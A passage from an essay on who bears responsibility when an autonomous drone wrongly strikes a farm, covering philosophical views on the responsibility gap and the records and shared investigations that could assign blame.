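In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be wrong to use some autonomous weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and these weapons would leave nobody. In his view, the programmers are not responsible if they warned that the machine might choose the wrong target, and a machine that learns will do things they could not have predicted. The commander accepted a risk by using it, but the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

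The farm strike is a weak example of this gap. Sparrow was thinking of machines that would act for their own reasons, while this drone compares shapes with a model and attacks when the match scores above a threshold set by an engineer. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that even advanced weapons do not make genuine choices, and that their apparent decisions result from decisions people made when they programmed and deployed them.

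Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offered another reply in 2016, using the engineering idea of tolerance. If a bridge collapses in a flood so rare that no reasonable standard required its builders to plan for it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. They think the same can be true when a weapon fails within a reasonable tolerance. The army could not use this defence if two of every three alarms were false, since no sensible regulator would accept that rate over farmland. If the drone had made one such mistake in ten thousand attacks, perhaps nobody would be to blame, and the weapon might still be safer for civilians than artillery.

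The families would then have nobody to blame, the result that troubled Sparrow. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof suggested in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when no individual acted wilfully. This would compensate the families without requiring a court to find anyone guilty. It would also give the army a financial reason to test the drone over farmland, though perhaps a small one during an invasion.

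Sharing a system also makes it harder to assign responsibility, even when a person chooses the target. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a harm and each can blame the others. If a pilot had picked the tractor because the module wrongly labelled the pipe as a gun, the module company could blame the footage, the ministry the training, and the pilot the label.

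In a 2013 article on autonomous weapons, Marcus Schulzke argues for dividing responsibility among the people who set the limits on what a weapon does. In the farm strike, most of the responsibility would fall on the officer and engineers who changed the setting. The module company would deserve a share if it had hidden its error rates, and the volunteers would deserve almost none. This seems right, but working out the shares takes evidence. When one company makes a whole drone, a single court can order it to open its files, even though many departments contributed. The files on the shared drone are in several countries, and any of their governments may declare its own part secret.

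### What open code would tell an investigator

Open code and shared test data could make it easier to find out what happened. An investigator can read ArduPilot's code without anyone's permission and check whether a steering fault could have caused the crash. ArduPilot records flights in a documented format that free tools can read. If the recognition model has open weights, the investigator can run that exact model on a picture of a tractor and pipe, even years later, and see whether it detects a gun. Experts from both sides could measure the model's error rates on the same test collection. Closed systems can be hard for even their owners to examine. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, doubts that the Pentagon always has access to the data it needs to check proprietary systems.

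An investigator can learn from public code what an autopilot can do, but not what a particular drone was running, because the army could have altered the software without publishing its changes. Finding ArduPilot in the wreckage also does little to identify who launched the drone, since anyone can install it, whereas the serial number on a commercial guidance module may lead to a buyer.

Officials' decisions can remain secret even when the code is public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The directive requires data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, but those personnel need not include anyone outside the department.

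To divide responsibility for the farm strike, an investigator would need these records:

- *The software as flown.* The version of the autopilot and model, the settings, and a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later alteration.
- *The change history.* Who altered the setting, who approved it, and what tests and legal review followed.
- *The orders.* The patrol area, time limit and permitted targets, and what the crew knew about civilians there.
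- *The flight record.* The video, the moment the link failed, and the label and confidence score that preceded the dive.
- *The module company's tests.* The error rates and a description of the training footage, including how many farm scenes it contained.
- *Warnings.* Dated complaints and accident reports that passed between the army and its suppliers, which are the best evidence of who knew what.

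When an airliner crashes, Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention allows the countries where it was designed, built, registered and operated to take part in the investigation, which can then gather evidence from all of them. The investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Allies that pool drone parts could write a similar right to take part into their agreements. An army at war would be reluctant to show foreigners its orders, but it might accept investigators from a country whose guidance modules it wanted to keep receiving.

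The flight record is the most likely to be missing. The drone destroys its memory when it explodes, and the jamming that cut off the pilot also stopped the video. A recorder tough enough to survive would add weight and cost to a cheap drone, and the enemy could recover it. The army could instead save the fingerprints, settings and orders at the ground station before each launch, which costs almost nothing. Those records would show who had allowed the drone to attack without human confirmation, though not why the model mistook a pipe for a gun.
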